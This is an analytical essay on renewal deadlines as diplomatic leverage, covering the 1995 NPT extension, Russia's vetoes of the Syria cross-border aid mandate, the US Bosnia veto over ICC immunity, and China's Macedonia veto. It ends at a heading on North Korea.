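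Some of the states that had sponsored Canada's draft for permanent extension might well have abandoned it if nothing had been added. Du Preez recalls delegates admitting in private that they had signed without instructions from their capitals, and thinks many non-aligned signatories would have voted for periodic extension. Dhanapala and Rydell say that Mexico's draft appealed to many of Canada's sponsors. The diplomats in Rotterdam also thought that governments would not have honoured their signatures without some "meat on the table". South African delegates have a motive for believing that their package was indispensable, but their former opponents in the negotiation agree with them. A majority probably supported permanence with something added, but nobody found out how large the majority for permanence alone would have been.

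The United States used pressure and practical help as well as argument to win support for permanence. *The New York Times* reported shortly after the conference that Clinton had sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Just before the conference opened, Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had pointed out that an American aid package had recently saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, left in the final week after his government stopped opposing permanence. According to Craig and colleagues, he resigned in protest at the retreat, which he blamed on outside pressure, but participants in the Rotterdam meeting said that the White House had asked Venezuela's leaders to remove him. The US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau, a Pacific microstate, to fly to New York.

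This was linkage, but it favoured the state that wanted renewal, because most of the governments whose votes Washington wanted depended on the United States for trade, aid or security. The majority rule also helped. Supporters of permanence needed 90 states but no particular one, so they could win over willing governments one at a time and leave the hardest cases alone. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, said in an interview soon after the conference that his side had looked for non-aligned countries that might support permanence and then "attempted to undermine and isolate the critics".

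In the same interview Westdal said, "Of course pressure was applied regarding the decision on extension". In 2017 he told Michal Onderco, one of the editors of the Rotterdam volume, that he did not think there had "yet been any arm twisting" when Canada was gathering support. The two remarks may be consistent, since the later one is only about that stage of the campaign. But the earlier one is better evidence, because Westdal made it while memories were fresh and it was an admission by someone on the winning side.

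### The package

Dhanapala thought that a contested vote would damage the treaty, even if permanence won, by showing that the parties had little shared confidence in it. From the second week he privately consulted 25 delegations, including all five nuclear-weapon states and the main non-aligned governments, on what could accompany permanence to make it acceptable to the rest. On 8 May he postponed the decision by 48 hours and presented a package of three documents.

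The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted three decisions, of which only Decision 3, the extension itself, was legally binding. Dhanapala called the other two politically binding. Decision 1 provides for review conferences to continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting, normally of ten working days, in each of the three preceding years. These meetings should discuss substance as well as procedure. Decision 2 contains twenty principles and objectives. The most specific is the completion of a treaty banning all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". Others call for negotiations to end the production of nuclear material for weapons and for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, but set no date for finishing either.

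Decision 3 extended the treaty indefinitely on the ground that "a majority exists among States party to the Treaty" for doing so. Dhanapala's earlier draft said the conference made this decision "by consensus", but he removed those words because some delegations did not want to appear to support permanence. Those delegations could still accept that most of the others supported it.

The nuclear-weapon states took care that nobody could later call the extension conditional. The preamble to Decision 3 "emphasizes" the other two decisions but does not make the extension depend on them. In Rotterdam the diplomats recalled that the drafters had even put the three decisions on separate lines so that the extension would not seem conditional. Indonesia and South Africa had insisted on connecting the documents, as Kimball and Rydell (2020) note in *The NPT in 1995*, but they got only a political connection.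 If the nuclear-weapon states broke their promises, the other parties could protest at the next review, but the treaty would stay in force.

### Egypt and the vote that nobody wanted

In 1994 Egypt told the United States that it would not support a permanent or even a long extension of the treaty unless Israel, which had nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection, first took a concrete step towards joining it. Israel took no such step. By the time of the conference, the Egyptians had concluded that they could not stop indefinite extension, so they sought whatever concessions they could get for accepting it.

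On 9 May, 14 Arab states introduced a resolution that called on Israel by name to join the treaty. The United States refused to let the text name Israel, but Egypt would not sponsor it otherwise. American officials bypassed the Egyptian delegation and appealed to President Hosni Mubarak, without success. Dhanapala had to delay the extension decision by another 24 hours. The final text calls on all Middle Eastern states outside the treaty, "without exception", to join it and accept IAEA inspection, and supports a zone in the region free of weapons of mass destruction. Since the Arab states would not sponsor this text, Graham agreed that the United States would do so with Russia and Britain. The conference adopted the three decisions and then the resolution on 11 May, all without a vote.

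Egypt's influence came from the wish to avoid a vote, not from Article X.2, which gave it one vote in 178. Once Dhanapala was seeking a decision that no delegation would oppose, any delegation could spoil it by asking for a vote, and Onderco and Nuti report that Egypt threatened to do this. The threat was limited because the supporters of permanence could hold the vote and win it, if the states that had signed in support stood by their signatures. Egypt could therefore demand only as much as they valued an uncontested decision over a contested one. That difference was small to Graham, who recalled in Rotterdam telling Dhanapala that the United States would be happy to win by one vote. A resolution that did not name Israel and set no deadline was about as much as Egypt could be expected to get.

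Kimball and Rydell say that the Middle East resolution was necessary to extend the treaty without a vote, while the introduction to the Rotterdam volume says that the treaty would have become permanent in any case. Both can be true, because the resolution was needed to avoid a vote, not to make the treaty permanent.

### Did the supporters of permanence want to end the leverage?

In 1995 the American government publicly defended permanence on grounds of security and stability. It could hardly have told the non-aligned states that it wanted to take away their bargaining power, so its silence is weak evidence that it had no such aim. Craig and colleagues believe its motive was power. They argue that the United States, as the only remaining superpower, had the most to lose if its adversaries acquired the one weapon that could deter it, and that the other parties gave up their only leverage over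 the nuclear powers by accepting permanence. They also ask why, if Washington cared about non-proliferation for its own sake, it did not simply recommit to disarmament and win the others over that way.

One possible reason for refusing binding conditions is that they would have made the treaty less stable. If its validity had depended on progress in disarmament, any party that thought progress too slow could have claimed that the treaty no longer bound it. A government worried only about stability would therefore also have refused conditions, so the refusal alone isn't evidence of any particular motive.

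Automatic 25-year periods would have given most of the stability of permanence, because 90 states would have had to vote to end the treaty, but would have kept a date on which the nuclear powers had to answer for their record. If stability had been Washington's only concern, this might have been a tolerable second choice. But Graham recalled in Rotterdam that, in talks with Dhanapala, he had ruled out an American vote for any option other than permanence. This suggests that Washington did not want a recurring date in any form, though Graham may also have been bargaining, since a negotiator who expects to win has no reason to reveal a second choice.

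In May 1995 *The Washington Post* quoted an unnamed American official as saying, "we've helped to kill the NAM by the work we've done here", referring to the Non-Aligned Movement. The remark shows satisfaction at weakening the group that would have used the leverage, but it concerns tactics more than the reason for wanting permanence. In 2018 the Rotterdam participants said the main American reason was fear of proliferation, with Iraq and Iran as examples, and mentioned a worry about what would happen once a fixed period ran out. They were speaking 23 years later, and several had spent their careers defending the result. Craig and colleagues quote no American official of the time who described removing leverage as an aim. Their closest evidence is a 2017 interview with Graham, which they cite for the claim that Washington was "very anxious" to keep non-proliferation and disarmament from becoming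 more tightly linked.

The two motives are also hard to separate in principle. The non-aligned states' leverage was the possibility that the treaty might one day lapse, which supporters of permanence called instability, so ending one meant ending the other. The American government seems to have known that permanence would end periodic bargaining and to have welcomed this, but the evidence does not show that it was the main purpose. An American motive also does not explain why a majority of states supported permanence. Many of the states that signed Canada's list had no nuclear weapons and were giving up their own leverage. Some did so under pressure, and others, like Italy, because they valued the treaty more than the chance to bargain over it.

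### What the decision bought

The approaching extension date led the nuclear powers to make concessions before the conference opened. The United States dropped its demand for the right to leave a future test ban after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the opening, the Security Council adopted Resolution 984 on security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have renounced them and to help those states if they are attacked with nuclear weapons. Many non-aligned governments had wanted the promises to be legally binding, but they were not. According to the Rotterdam participants, officials in Washington had concluded by November 1994 that permanence would not pass without some concessions. The five nuclear powers preferred to make them in advance, to build goodwill, rather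 than as new obligations under the review process.

The extension date explains only part of this. Craig and colleagues observe that by the mid-1990s the main nuclear powers had enough data from past explosions to maintain their weapons programmes, so a test ban would mostly hinder newcomers. The United States had its own reasons to want a ban. The date probably sped up the decision and fixed a year for it.

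Opinions differed from the start on how much the nuclear powers had conceded in return for a permanent treaty. *The Washington Post* judged on 14 May 1995 that the United States had given up "surprisingly little". Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, the best-known advocate of disarmament among the delegates, later wrote that the international community had "squandered a unique opportunity". Dhanapala and Rydell think that the non-aligned states recovered some of their lost leverage through the yardsticks and the stronger reviews. The sceptics seem closer to the truth, because a review lets governments complain, but the nuclear powers lose nothing they need if it goes badly, and they did not carry out everything they had promised in 1995.

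The non-nuclear-weapon states might have obtained more. The participants in Rotterdam said that the United States had been prepared to consider legally binding security assurances if it needed to make a further concession, but never had to offer them. China's refusal to move might have prevented a joint promise by all five powers. Still, the supporters of permanence were evidently willing to concede more than they did. Their opponents were divided, many wanted the treaty to continue whatever happened, and they had only one date on which to bargain.

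Extending the treaty for rolling periods would have given its members another decision date about 25 years later. Du Preez suspects that they could not have agreed on a further extension by then, because relations between them had badly deteriorated and their 2022 review conference failed to reach consensus. But one government can block a review conference's final document, whereas an extension needed only a majority. Under Indonesia's 1995 proposal, the treaty would have continued unless about half of its members voted to end it. The risk of expiry would have been greater under South Africa's version, which required a majority vote for each new period.

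## How did Russia use the renewals of the Syria aid mandate?

The UN Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members to renew a mandate, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto the renewal. Russia could therefore prevent a renewal by itself, which would have taken about half the parties to the NPT under Indonesia's proposal.

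### A mandate for 180 days

By July 2014 the Syrian civil war had left more than 10 million people in need of aid, over 4.5 million of them in places that aid workers could rarely reach. The UN Security Council had demanded better access in February, but the Syrian government still refused to consent to aid deliveries across its borders, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2014).

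On 14 July 2014 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2165, which let the UN bring aid into Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The text, printed in the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014), names four crossings: Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. UN agencies and their partners only had to notify the government, and UN monitors would check the cargo during loading in the neighbouring country. Paragraph 5, the expiry clause, ended the authorisation and the monitoring after 180 days. It did not apply to the rest of the resolution, such as the order to all parties to let aid through.

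Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, could have vetoed the resolution. That spring, it and China had vetoed a draft that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that Resolution 2165 respected Syrian sovereignty and contained no automatic mechanism for the use of force. The mandate's short term may also have influenced Russia's decision not to veto it. Safronkov (2017), in *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, recalled that everyone had assumed the arrangement was "a temporary emergency measure" that infringed on Syria's sovereignty. The short term resembles the insurance that Koremenos describes, and Russia might well have vetoed a permanent mandate, although nobody proposed one.

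### The renewals

The table lists each renewal and each failed attempt. Votes are in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Resolution or draft | Crossings | Length | Vote | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2014 | 2165 | 4 | 180 days | 15–0–0 | Created the mandate |
| Dec 2014 | 2191 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | Longer term |
| Dec 2015 | 2258 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | No cut |
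| Dec 2016 | 2332 | 4 | 12 months | 15–0–0 | No cut |
| Dec 2017 | 2393 | 4 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | Russia, China and Bolivia abstained; review of the operation |
| Dec 2018 | 2449 | 4 | 12 months | 13–0–2 | Russia and China abstained |
| 20 Dec 2019 | Belgian, German and Kuwaiti draft | 3 | 6 or 12 months (reports differ) | 13–2–0 | Russia and China vetoed |
| 20 Dec 2019 | Russian draft | 2 | 6 months | 5–6–4 | Failed |
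| 10 Jan 2020 | 2504 | 2 | 6 months | 11–0–4 | Closed the Iraqi and Jordanian crossings |
| 7 July 2020 | Belgian and German draft | 2 | 12 months | 13–2–0 | Russia and China vetoed |
| 8 July 2020 | Russian draft | 1 | 6 months | 4–7–4 | Failed |
| 10 July 2020 | Belgian and German draft | 2 | 6 months | 13–2–0 | Russia and China vetoed |
| 10 July 2020 | Russian draft | 1 | 12 months | 4–7–4 | Failed |
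| 11 July 2020 | 2533 | 1 | 12 months | 12–0–3 | Closed Bab al-Salam |
| 9 July 2021 | 2585 | 1 | 6 + 6 months | 15–0–0 | More on aid across front lines and on repairs |
| 8 July 2022 | Irish and Norwegian draft | 1 | 6 + 6 months | 13–1–1 | Russia vetoed |
| 8 July 2022 | Russian draft | 1 | 6 months | Too few votes | Failed |
| 12 July 2022 | 2642 | 1 | 6 months | 12–0–3 | Second six months needed a new resolution |
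| 9 Jan 2023 | 2672 | 1 | 6 months | 15–0–0 | Ran to 10 July 2023 |
| 11 July 2023 | Brazilian and Swiss draft | 1 | 9 months | 13–1–1 | Russia vetoed |
| 11 July 2023 | Russian draft | 1 | 6 months | 2–3–10 | Failed; no mandate remained |

In December 2017 Russia abstained for the first time. In Resolution 2393, the Council kept the four crossings and the 12-month term but asked the Secretary-General to review the operation within six months. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2393 (2017), Security Council Renews Authorization* (2017), it also asked Damascus to answer promptly when the UN requested permission for "cross-line" deliveries, which travel from government-held territory across a front line. Russia and China wanted these deliveries to replace the ones from abroad. Safronkov told the Council that Russia expected the review to help bring the cross-border operation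 to its "inevitable end".

### The cuts of 2020

In late 2019 Belgium, Germany and Kuwait were the penholders, the members that draft the Council's resolutions on a subject. They first proposed five crossings for a year, then reduced the number to three, according to an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN defeats rival resolutions to keep Syria cross-border aid*. That report puts the renewal in their final draft at six months, while a Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Russia casts 14th UN veto on Syria to block cross-border aid*, puts it at twelve. Russia's draft offered only the two Turkish crossings, for six months. Both drafts failed on 20 December. On 10 January, a few hours before the mandate ran out, the Council adopted Resolution 2504, which authorised the same crossings and duration that Russia had offered.

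Russia and China abstained. Britain and the United States also abstained, in protest at the cuts. The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, said that the text was the only way to get any aid through and that the United States could not veto it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council beats midnight deadline, approves Syria cross-border aid in contentious vote* (2020). Romer and Rosenthal's voters accepted oversized school budgets for a similar reason.

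Six months later Russia opened the talks by asking to close Bab al-Salam as well. The *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the concessions made by the penholders, now only Belgium and Germany. They gave up on reopening the Iraqi crossing, then offered to renew both Turkish crossings for six months instead of twelve, and finally suggested keeping Bab al-Salam open for three more months. Russia refused each time. It gave way on length by offering twelve months for Bab al-Hawa alone, and the Council agreed to that on 11 July, the day after the mandate expired.

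The supporters could at least plan for a year, but they had lost three of the four crossings in seven months. According to the Secretary-General's report that August (United Nations, 2020), closing Bab al-Salam meant that aid convoys bound for northern Aleppo had to travel further, on poor and congested roads, and cross lines of control. Bab al-Hawa had been working at high capacity even before the cut.

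### Shorter terms and aid across front lines

The 2021 renewal went better for the supporters, largely because Russia and the United States were talking. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met on 16 June, and their envoys discussed the outline of a deal on 2 July. The two governments completed it overnight on 8–9 July, after Russia had proposed a rival six-month draft. According to Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021), Russia obtained stronger language on cross-line aid, new reporting requirements, and support for "early recovery" projects such as repairs to water systems, clinics and schools. Western governments had been wary of these projects because they might strengthen the Syrian government. Russia apparently also wanted language on Western sanctions, but the United States refused.

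In July 2021, Security Council members could not agree on how long to renew the mandate, so they chose wording that each side could interpret differently. The resolution renewed the authorization for aid through the Bab al-Hawa crossing for six months and then for six more, "subject to" a report by the Secretary-General on transparency and on progress with cross-line aid. Britain, France and the United States said this meant twelve months. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, told reporters that "six plus six is twelve" but that the second half depended on progress. The second half began in January 2022 without another vote, so the clause worked much like tacit renewal.

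In 2022 Russia used its veto to secure a separate vote on the second six months of the mandate. Ireland and Norway had proposed another renewal of six months plus six. Russia vetoed it because, its diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy told the General Assembly, it amounted to a 12-month mandate (Security Council Report 2022). The mandate lapsed on 10 July. Two days later the Council adopted Resolution 2642, which renewed it for six months and required a new resolution for any further extension. An ambassador who asked not to be named told the AFP news agency that "Russia forced everyone's hand" and that "We could not let people die."

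Shorter terms limited the mandate and gave Russia twice as many renewal dates. Human Rights Watch, quoted in The New Arab's *UN Security Council passes 6-month extension of cross-border Syria aid*, accused Russia of blackmail and complained that the authorisation would now run out in the middle of winter. The winter date does not prove that Russia was trying to increase the pressure, because the first mandate, which ran for 180 days from 14 July, had also expired on 10 January, and the annual mandates kept that date until 2020.

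In January 2023 all fifteen members voted to renew the mandate for another six months. Nebenzia called Russia's vote a "difficult decision" in his *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia* and said it did not change Russia's position of principle.

### The end in July 2023

On 6 February 2023 an earthquake struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. A week later the Syrian government opened two more crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, for three months, and in May it extended them for another three. Because Damascus had consented, the UN could use both without a Council mandate. *The Demise of the Syria Cross-Border Aid Mechanism* (Landgren, Redhal and colleagues, 2023) reports that in private discussions of the renewal, people cited these crossings as a model for delivering aid if the mandate ended.

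The penholders, now Brazil and Switzerland, circulated a draft on 29 June that would renew the mandate for the Bab al-Hawa crossing for 12 months. Russia wanted six months. Britain and the United States asked the Council to also authorise the two crossings opened after the earthquake, but neither Russia nor China would accept this. On 10 July, the last day of the mandate, the ten elected members agreed on nine months as a compromise. The United Arab Emirates then passed on changes that Russia and Syria wanted, including a renewal of six months followed by three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. The penholders left this out because they thought most members would reject it.

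The mandate expired on the night of 10 July 2023. The next morning, thirteen Security Council members voted for a draft that would have renewed it for nine months, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Only Russia and China then voted for Russia's own draft. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Russia's draft would have renewed the mandate for the Bab al-Hawa crossing until 10 January 2024. It also asked for a report on how sanctions affected aid, and called for sanctions not to interfere with humanitarian work (Lederer, 2023, *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*, Associated Press).

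Nebenzia had ruled out a "technical rollover", the usual way of gaining time, which briefly extends an existing mandate while talks continue. He said that Russia would not support one "for any term", according to the Russian news agency TASS. He told the Council that the mechanism could shut down if the Russian draft failed.

Russia's veto ended the mandate, but the three Western permanent members also rejected the only text Russia would accept. Even if all ten elected members had supported Russia's draft, any one of their three votes against it would have vetoed it. France said a six-month term would leave Syrians in uncertainty in winter. All three governments had nevertheless voted for a six-month term in January, although that one ended in summer. They may also have expected Russia to make another offer. Landgren and colleagues observe that Russia's earlier vetoes had become part of the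 negotiation, and that the mandate's abrupt end surprised many Council members and UN officials.

### Sovereignty and need

Russia argued that the war had changed since 2014. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2019) says that the Syrian authorities had recovered much of the country and had formally asked the UN to stop sending aid across the border without their agreement. It adds that the Jordanian crossing had been closed since 2018 and only seven of 2,000 convoys in 2019 had used the Iraqi one. Russia and Syria also said that armed groups in Idlib, the last large area held by the opposition, were taking aid. UN monitors could check a lorry's cargo at the border, but Russia complained that the Council did not know enough about who received the aid inside Syria.

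The number of convoys, seven, is a poor measure of how much the Iraqi crossing at Al Yarubiyah mattered, because medicines take up little room and a few convoys can supply many people. Belgium told the Council that medical aid through the crossing reached 1.4 million people, and France said that 40 percent of the medicines delivered to the north-east came that way.

Cross-line aid was a poor substitute for cross-border aid. In 2017, convoys across the front lines reached an average of only a quarter of the people the UN had planned to supply that way each month. In June 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Council that such deliveries could never replace cross-border aid at its existing scale. Russia blamed the armed groups in Idlib for blocking convoys, while France accused Damascus of granting few permits and diverting supplies. There is evidence that both sides obstructed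 aid, but Russia was asking people in Idlib to depend on a government that was at war with the forces around them and had besieged other opposition areas. Russia's argument was stronger for places that Damascus had retaken than for the north-west. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Cross-Border Aid Operations into Syria’s North-West for Six Months* (2022) reports a British estimate that 2.4 million people there relied entirely on the cross-border operation.

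### A price or an end?

Russia's stated aim hardly changed. Safronkov spoke of the operation's inevitable end two years before Russia first vetoed a renewal. In July 2020 Russia described its goal as gradually closing the crossings and phasing out the whole mechanism. Almost every change it won served that goal by removing a crossing, bringing the next expiry date closer or promoting cross-line aid as the alternative. Once Russia had closed a crossing, it never agreed to let the Council reopen it.

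Russia, however, seems to have wanted more than an end to the mandate. It could have vetoed every renewal from 2019 and offered nothing, but it offered its own draft each time and allowed Bab al-Hawa to stay open for three and a half years after its first veto. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* suggests that this suited both Russia and Syria. Landgren and colleagues explain that the debates gave the two governments a platform to criticise sanctions and ask for early recovery funding.

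Relief from sanctions would have been the clearest case of linkage, because it had the least to do with who controlled the crossings, but Russia consented in 2021 and twice more without getting it. None of the known drafts or proposed changes from 2023 contains a demand about Ukraine, although the negotiations took place during the war there and shortly before a deal on Ukrainian grain exports collapsed.

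The changes that Russia and Syria proposed on the last day are the most informative evidence of how Russia used the renewals. The elected members were offering nine months. The changes kept the same total but split it into six months and a further three that would need the Syrian government's approval. If the penholders had accepted, the Council would have conceded that cross-border aid depended at least partly on Syrian consent, which the mandate was meant to avoid.

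I think Russia wanted the mandate to end eventually and sought concessions in return for extending it. By July 2023 it had less reason to accept another extension. Damascus had shown after the earthquake that it could open crossings itself, so a lapse could give Russia's ally control of the aid without necessarily stopping it. This is an inference from public conduct. Russia may instead simply have expected the other Council members to accept a six-month extension, as they had before.

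### Did the UN need a mandate?

Some international lawyers and aid organisations argued that the UN could have continued delivering aid across the border without the Council's authorisation. If they were right, Russia's veto should have given it little leverage.

Both sides largely agreed that, under humanitarian law, relief operations need the consent of the state concerned, but the state may not refuse it arbitrarily. Resolution 2165 notes the Secretary-General's view that arbitrarily withholding consent to open the necessary crossings violates that law. The lawyers argued from this that when a government refuses arbitrarily, impartial relief may go in anyway. They could also cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States that strictly humanitarian aid is not unlawful intervention.

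The second step is difficult because a government may break the law by refusing consent without giving the UN a right to enter. Somebody also has to decide that a refusal is arbitrary, and the Syrian government always had a reason to offer, such as the presence of armed groups that the Security Council itself lists as terrorist.

Council members also argued about Syria's consent, but mostly about whether deliveries under a mandate required it. In January 2020 Russia said that Syria must approve all deliveries, while Britain, Estonia and the United States said that it need not. On that point, the text of Resolution 2165 plainly supports the Western reading because it requires only notification. Russia also tried to insert a reference to General Assembly Resolution 46/182, the 1991 text on humanitarian aid that calls for the affected country's consent. Belgium objected that the cross-border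 system was an exception to those principles. That was a good reason to reject Russia's amendment, but it also suggests that deliveries without a Council mandate would need Syria's consent.

UN officials also had practical reasons for caution, because their agencies worked from Damascus as well as from Turkey and needed the government's permission to reach people elsewhere in Syria. When the mandate expired in 2023, the UN stopped its convoys through Bab al-Hawa. This mattered more in the bargaining than who had the better legal argument, because Russia's threat worked as long as everyone expected the convoys to stop. If the Secretary-General had announced beforehand that they would continue, and Council members had believed him, a veto would have changed much less.

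### After the lapse

On 13 July, two days after the vote, Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, wrote that the UN could use Bab al-Hawa for six months "in full cooperation and coordination with the Syrian Government". He set two conditions. UN staff were not to communicate with groups Damascus considered terrorist, and the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent were to supervise and facilitate distribution. The UN's humanitarian office replied the next day that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for deliveries, but it rejected both conditions because aid workers had to talk to whoever controlled an area and neither the Red Cross nor the Red Crescent was present in north-west Syria.

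Meanwhile aid traffic fell sharply. Bab al-Hawa had carried about 85 percent of the UN aid that reached the north-west by lorry. On 10 July 79 lorries crossed there and 20 crossed at Bab al-Salam, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). Only 21 more had entered by the end of the month, all through Bab al-Salam. The UN had been building up stocks before the vote, so the first half of 2022 is a fairer baseline than 10 July. More than 4,600 lorries used Bab al-Hawa in those six months, or about 24 a day. The stocks kept aid going for a while, so deliveries to people probably fell less than traffic did.

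In early August the UN and Syria settled the matter in an exchange of letters. The UN kept a version of its border monitoring, and its humanitarian chief, Martin Griffiths, said only that a role for the two Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations "may be explored when circumstances permit". Syria therefore got less than it had first demanded, but it secured the principle that aid crossed with its permission. Convoys returned to Bab al-Hawa in September.

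That permission also had end dates. Damascus had opened Bab al-Hawa for six months, and in August it extended the two earthquake crossings for three months. The UN no longer had to negotiate with Russia in New York, but it had to ask the Syrian government for each extension, and no other state had a vote.

Council members also disagreed about how much had expired. Russia said the lapse had ended all the Council's work on humanitarian aid in Syria, including the regular reports it had required. Other members replied that only the authorisation of the crossing had expired. Their argument was stronger for the original resolution, whose expiry clause covers only the authorisation and the monitoring.

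The mandate was originally needed because President Bashar al-Assad's government would not let aid reach its opponents. That government fell in December 2024. The new authorities came largely from Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that had controlled Idlib, and they let UN aid continue to cross from Turkey.

### The difference from 1995

The NPT and the Syria mandate each had a date by which states had to decide on an extension, but the consequences of failing to decide were much clearer for Syria. Under Resolution 2165, the authorisation would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, and in 2023 it expired. In 1995, nobody could be sure that a deadlock would end the NPT.

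The voting rules also differed, since Russia could block a renewal of the Syria mandate alone, while no single state could have stopped the NPT from being made permanent. The penholders' drafts that Russia vetoed between 2019 and 2023 each had 13 votes, four more than the Council needed. Without the veto, the Council would have kept three crossings in December 2019 and the mandate would have continued after July 2023, even with the same expiry dates.

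Russia could have vetoed the renewals of the cross-border mandate from 2014 to 2016, but it voted for each one. Its leverage became important only when it was willing to see the mandate shrink or lapse. Syria asked for the mandate to end, and Russia increasingly took its side. In 1995, by contrast, very few parties wanted the NPT to lapse, even among the non-aligned states that hoped to use its renewal as leverage.

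Russia also had a substitute that suited it, because Damascus could admit aid on its own terms. The people in Idlib and the governments that paid for their aid had no comparable alternative, since the other crossings could not carry as much and cross-line convoys were unreliable. When the NPT came up for extension in 1995, neither the nuclear powers nor the non-aligned states had another treaty ready. If the extension had required every party's consent, Egypt could have asked for much more than a resolution that did not name Israel, but it would also have been threatening to end a treaty it could not replace.

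## Who else has used a renewal date as leverage, and how often?

Permanent members of the Security Council besides Russia have also blocked renewals. The United States vetoed one in 2002 and China vetoed one in 1999, and both wanted something unrelated to the mandate.

### The United States and the Bosnia mission

In 2002 the United States announced that it would oppose renewing the mandate of every UN peacekeeping operation unless American peacekeepers were exempted from prosecution by the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422 . 1487* (2016). The court was due to start work on 1 July, and the United States rejected its jurisdiction and feared politicised prosecutions. The threat extended to a mission the United States had supported for years, which monitored and advised the local police in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

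The Bosnian mandate ran out in June. The Council first extended it by ten days to allow more talks. On 30 June the United States vetoed a renewal to the end of the year, with 13 members in favour and Bulgaria abstaining. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that the veto was not directed at the people of Bosnia (United Nations, 2002). Secretary-General Kofi Annan said the reasons for the veto had nothing to do with the mission's work. France's ambassador suggested that Washington could simply withdraw its 46 police officers. Britain's ambassador found the veto hard to understand, because a separate war crimes tribunal already had jurisdiction in Bosnia.

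This was a fairly pure case of hold-up. The United States did not want the mission to close. Immediately after the veto, it let the Council extend the mandate for three days, as a later United Nations press release records, and then until 15 July. The mission was due to hand over to a European Union force in December, so Washington was risking only six months of the mission's work. The threat to all the other peacekeeping missions probably worried the Council more.

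On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422 and then renewed the Bosnian mandate. In the resolution, the Council asked the ICC to refrain for twelve months from investigating or prosecuting peacekeepers from states outside the Court (United Nations, 2002). It also said it intended to renew the request each July "for as long as may be necessary". Canada, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa objected that yearly renewals would amount to a permanent obstacle to the Court.

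They overestimated how long the renewals would last. The United States now needed nine votes every year to renew the exemption, and it could not use its veto to get them. In June 2003 the exemption passed with 12 votes, while France, Germany and Syria abstained. France said it had agreed in 2002 because a vital peacekeeping mission was in danger and because of American concerns, and that neither reason still applied (United Nations, 2003).

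In May 2004 Washington asked for a third year of the exemption. A Council diplomat thought it would probably have won nine votes if it had called the vote at once, according to Fox News' *U.S. Drops Bid for War Crimes Exemption*. But Washington waited while the Council dealt with the handover of power in Iraq. In those weeks the Abu Ghraib prisoner abuse scandal grew, and Annan spoke out against the exemption. By 23 June the United States had five firm votes. It offered to make this extension the last, but failed to win over its opponents and withdrew the draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Bid to Exempt Troops From Global Court*. The exemption expired a week later, and Washington recalled some of its peacekeepers, according to UN News' *United States to withdraw some peacekeepers, UN confirms*.

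RFE/RL (2004) reported that the United States gave up partly because it had by then secured a substitute, bilateral protections with nearly 90 states. It could still have threatened another mission, and a State Department spokesman hinted that it might.

### China, Macedonia and Taiwan

From 1992, UN troops watched Macedonia's borders to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. China backed the force and its extensions, most recently in July 1998. On 27 January 1999, a new Macedonian government, hoping for a great deal of aid, established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. According to Tubilewicz (2004), in *Taiwan's “Macedonian Project,” 1999–2001*, the Chinese ambassador warned four days later that Beijing would break off relations and reconsider its support for the force unless Macedonia reversed the decision. The force's mandate was due to expire on 28 February.

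China vetoed the renewal on 25 February, with 13 members in favour and Russia abstaining. Its ambassador said the force had met its goals and the UN should spend its scarce money where the need was greater, such as in Africa. Macedonia's ambassador told the Council that the opposition rested on "bilateral considerations", according to the United Nations (1999). He was almost certainly right, because China had linked its vote to Taiwan in January, and the danger had grown since China last agreed to an extension. The Secretary-General had recommended another six months because of the fighting in neighbouring Kosovo.

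Critics said Macedonia should have waited until after the vote to recognise Taiwan. If it had done so in March, China would have had no renewal to block for six months. The government did not think the timing mattered, because it expected American pressure or China's conscience to prevent a veto.

The veto did not get China what it had asked for, and the prospect of future vetoes seems to have helped it more. The UN force went home, but Macedonia kept its ties with Taiwan for more than two years, and its prime minister seemed pleased that NATO troops would take the UN's place. Macedonia restored relations with Beijing only in June 2001, during an armed revolt by ethnic Albanians, when it might have needed the Council to approve peacekeepers. Tubilewicz thinks this concern was important but that disappointment with Taiwan mattered too. Macedonian leaders had spoken of more than a billion dollars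 in aid and investment, but by mid-2000 their foreign ministry had counted $6.4 million in direct financial assistance.

China had been more successful with Guatemala, which also recognised Taiwan. In January 1997 China vetoed the dispatch of 155 military observers to monitor Guatemala's peace accords. It dropped its opposition two weeks later, after Guatemala reportedly promised to stop supporting Taiwan's yearly attempts to join the UN. China also twice threatened to veto UN troops for Haiti, and the Council responded by renaming the mission and having the United States and Canada pay for the troops. The Guatemalan observers would have been a new deployment, so a permanent member can demand concessions for creating a measure as well as for renewing one.

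### Russia and the North Korea panel

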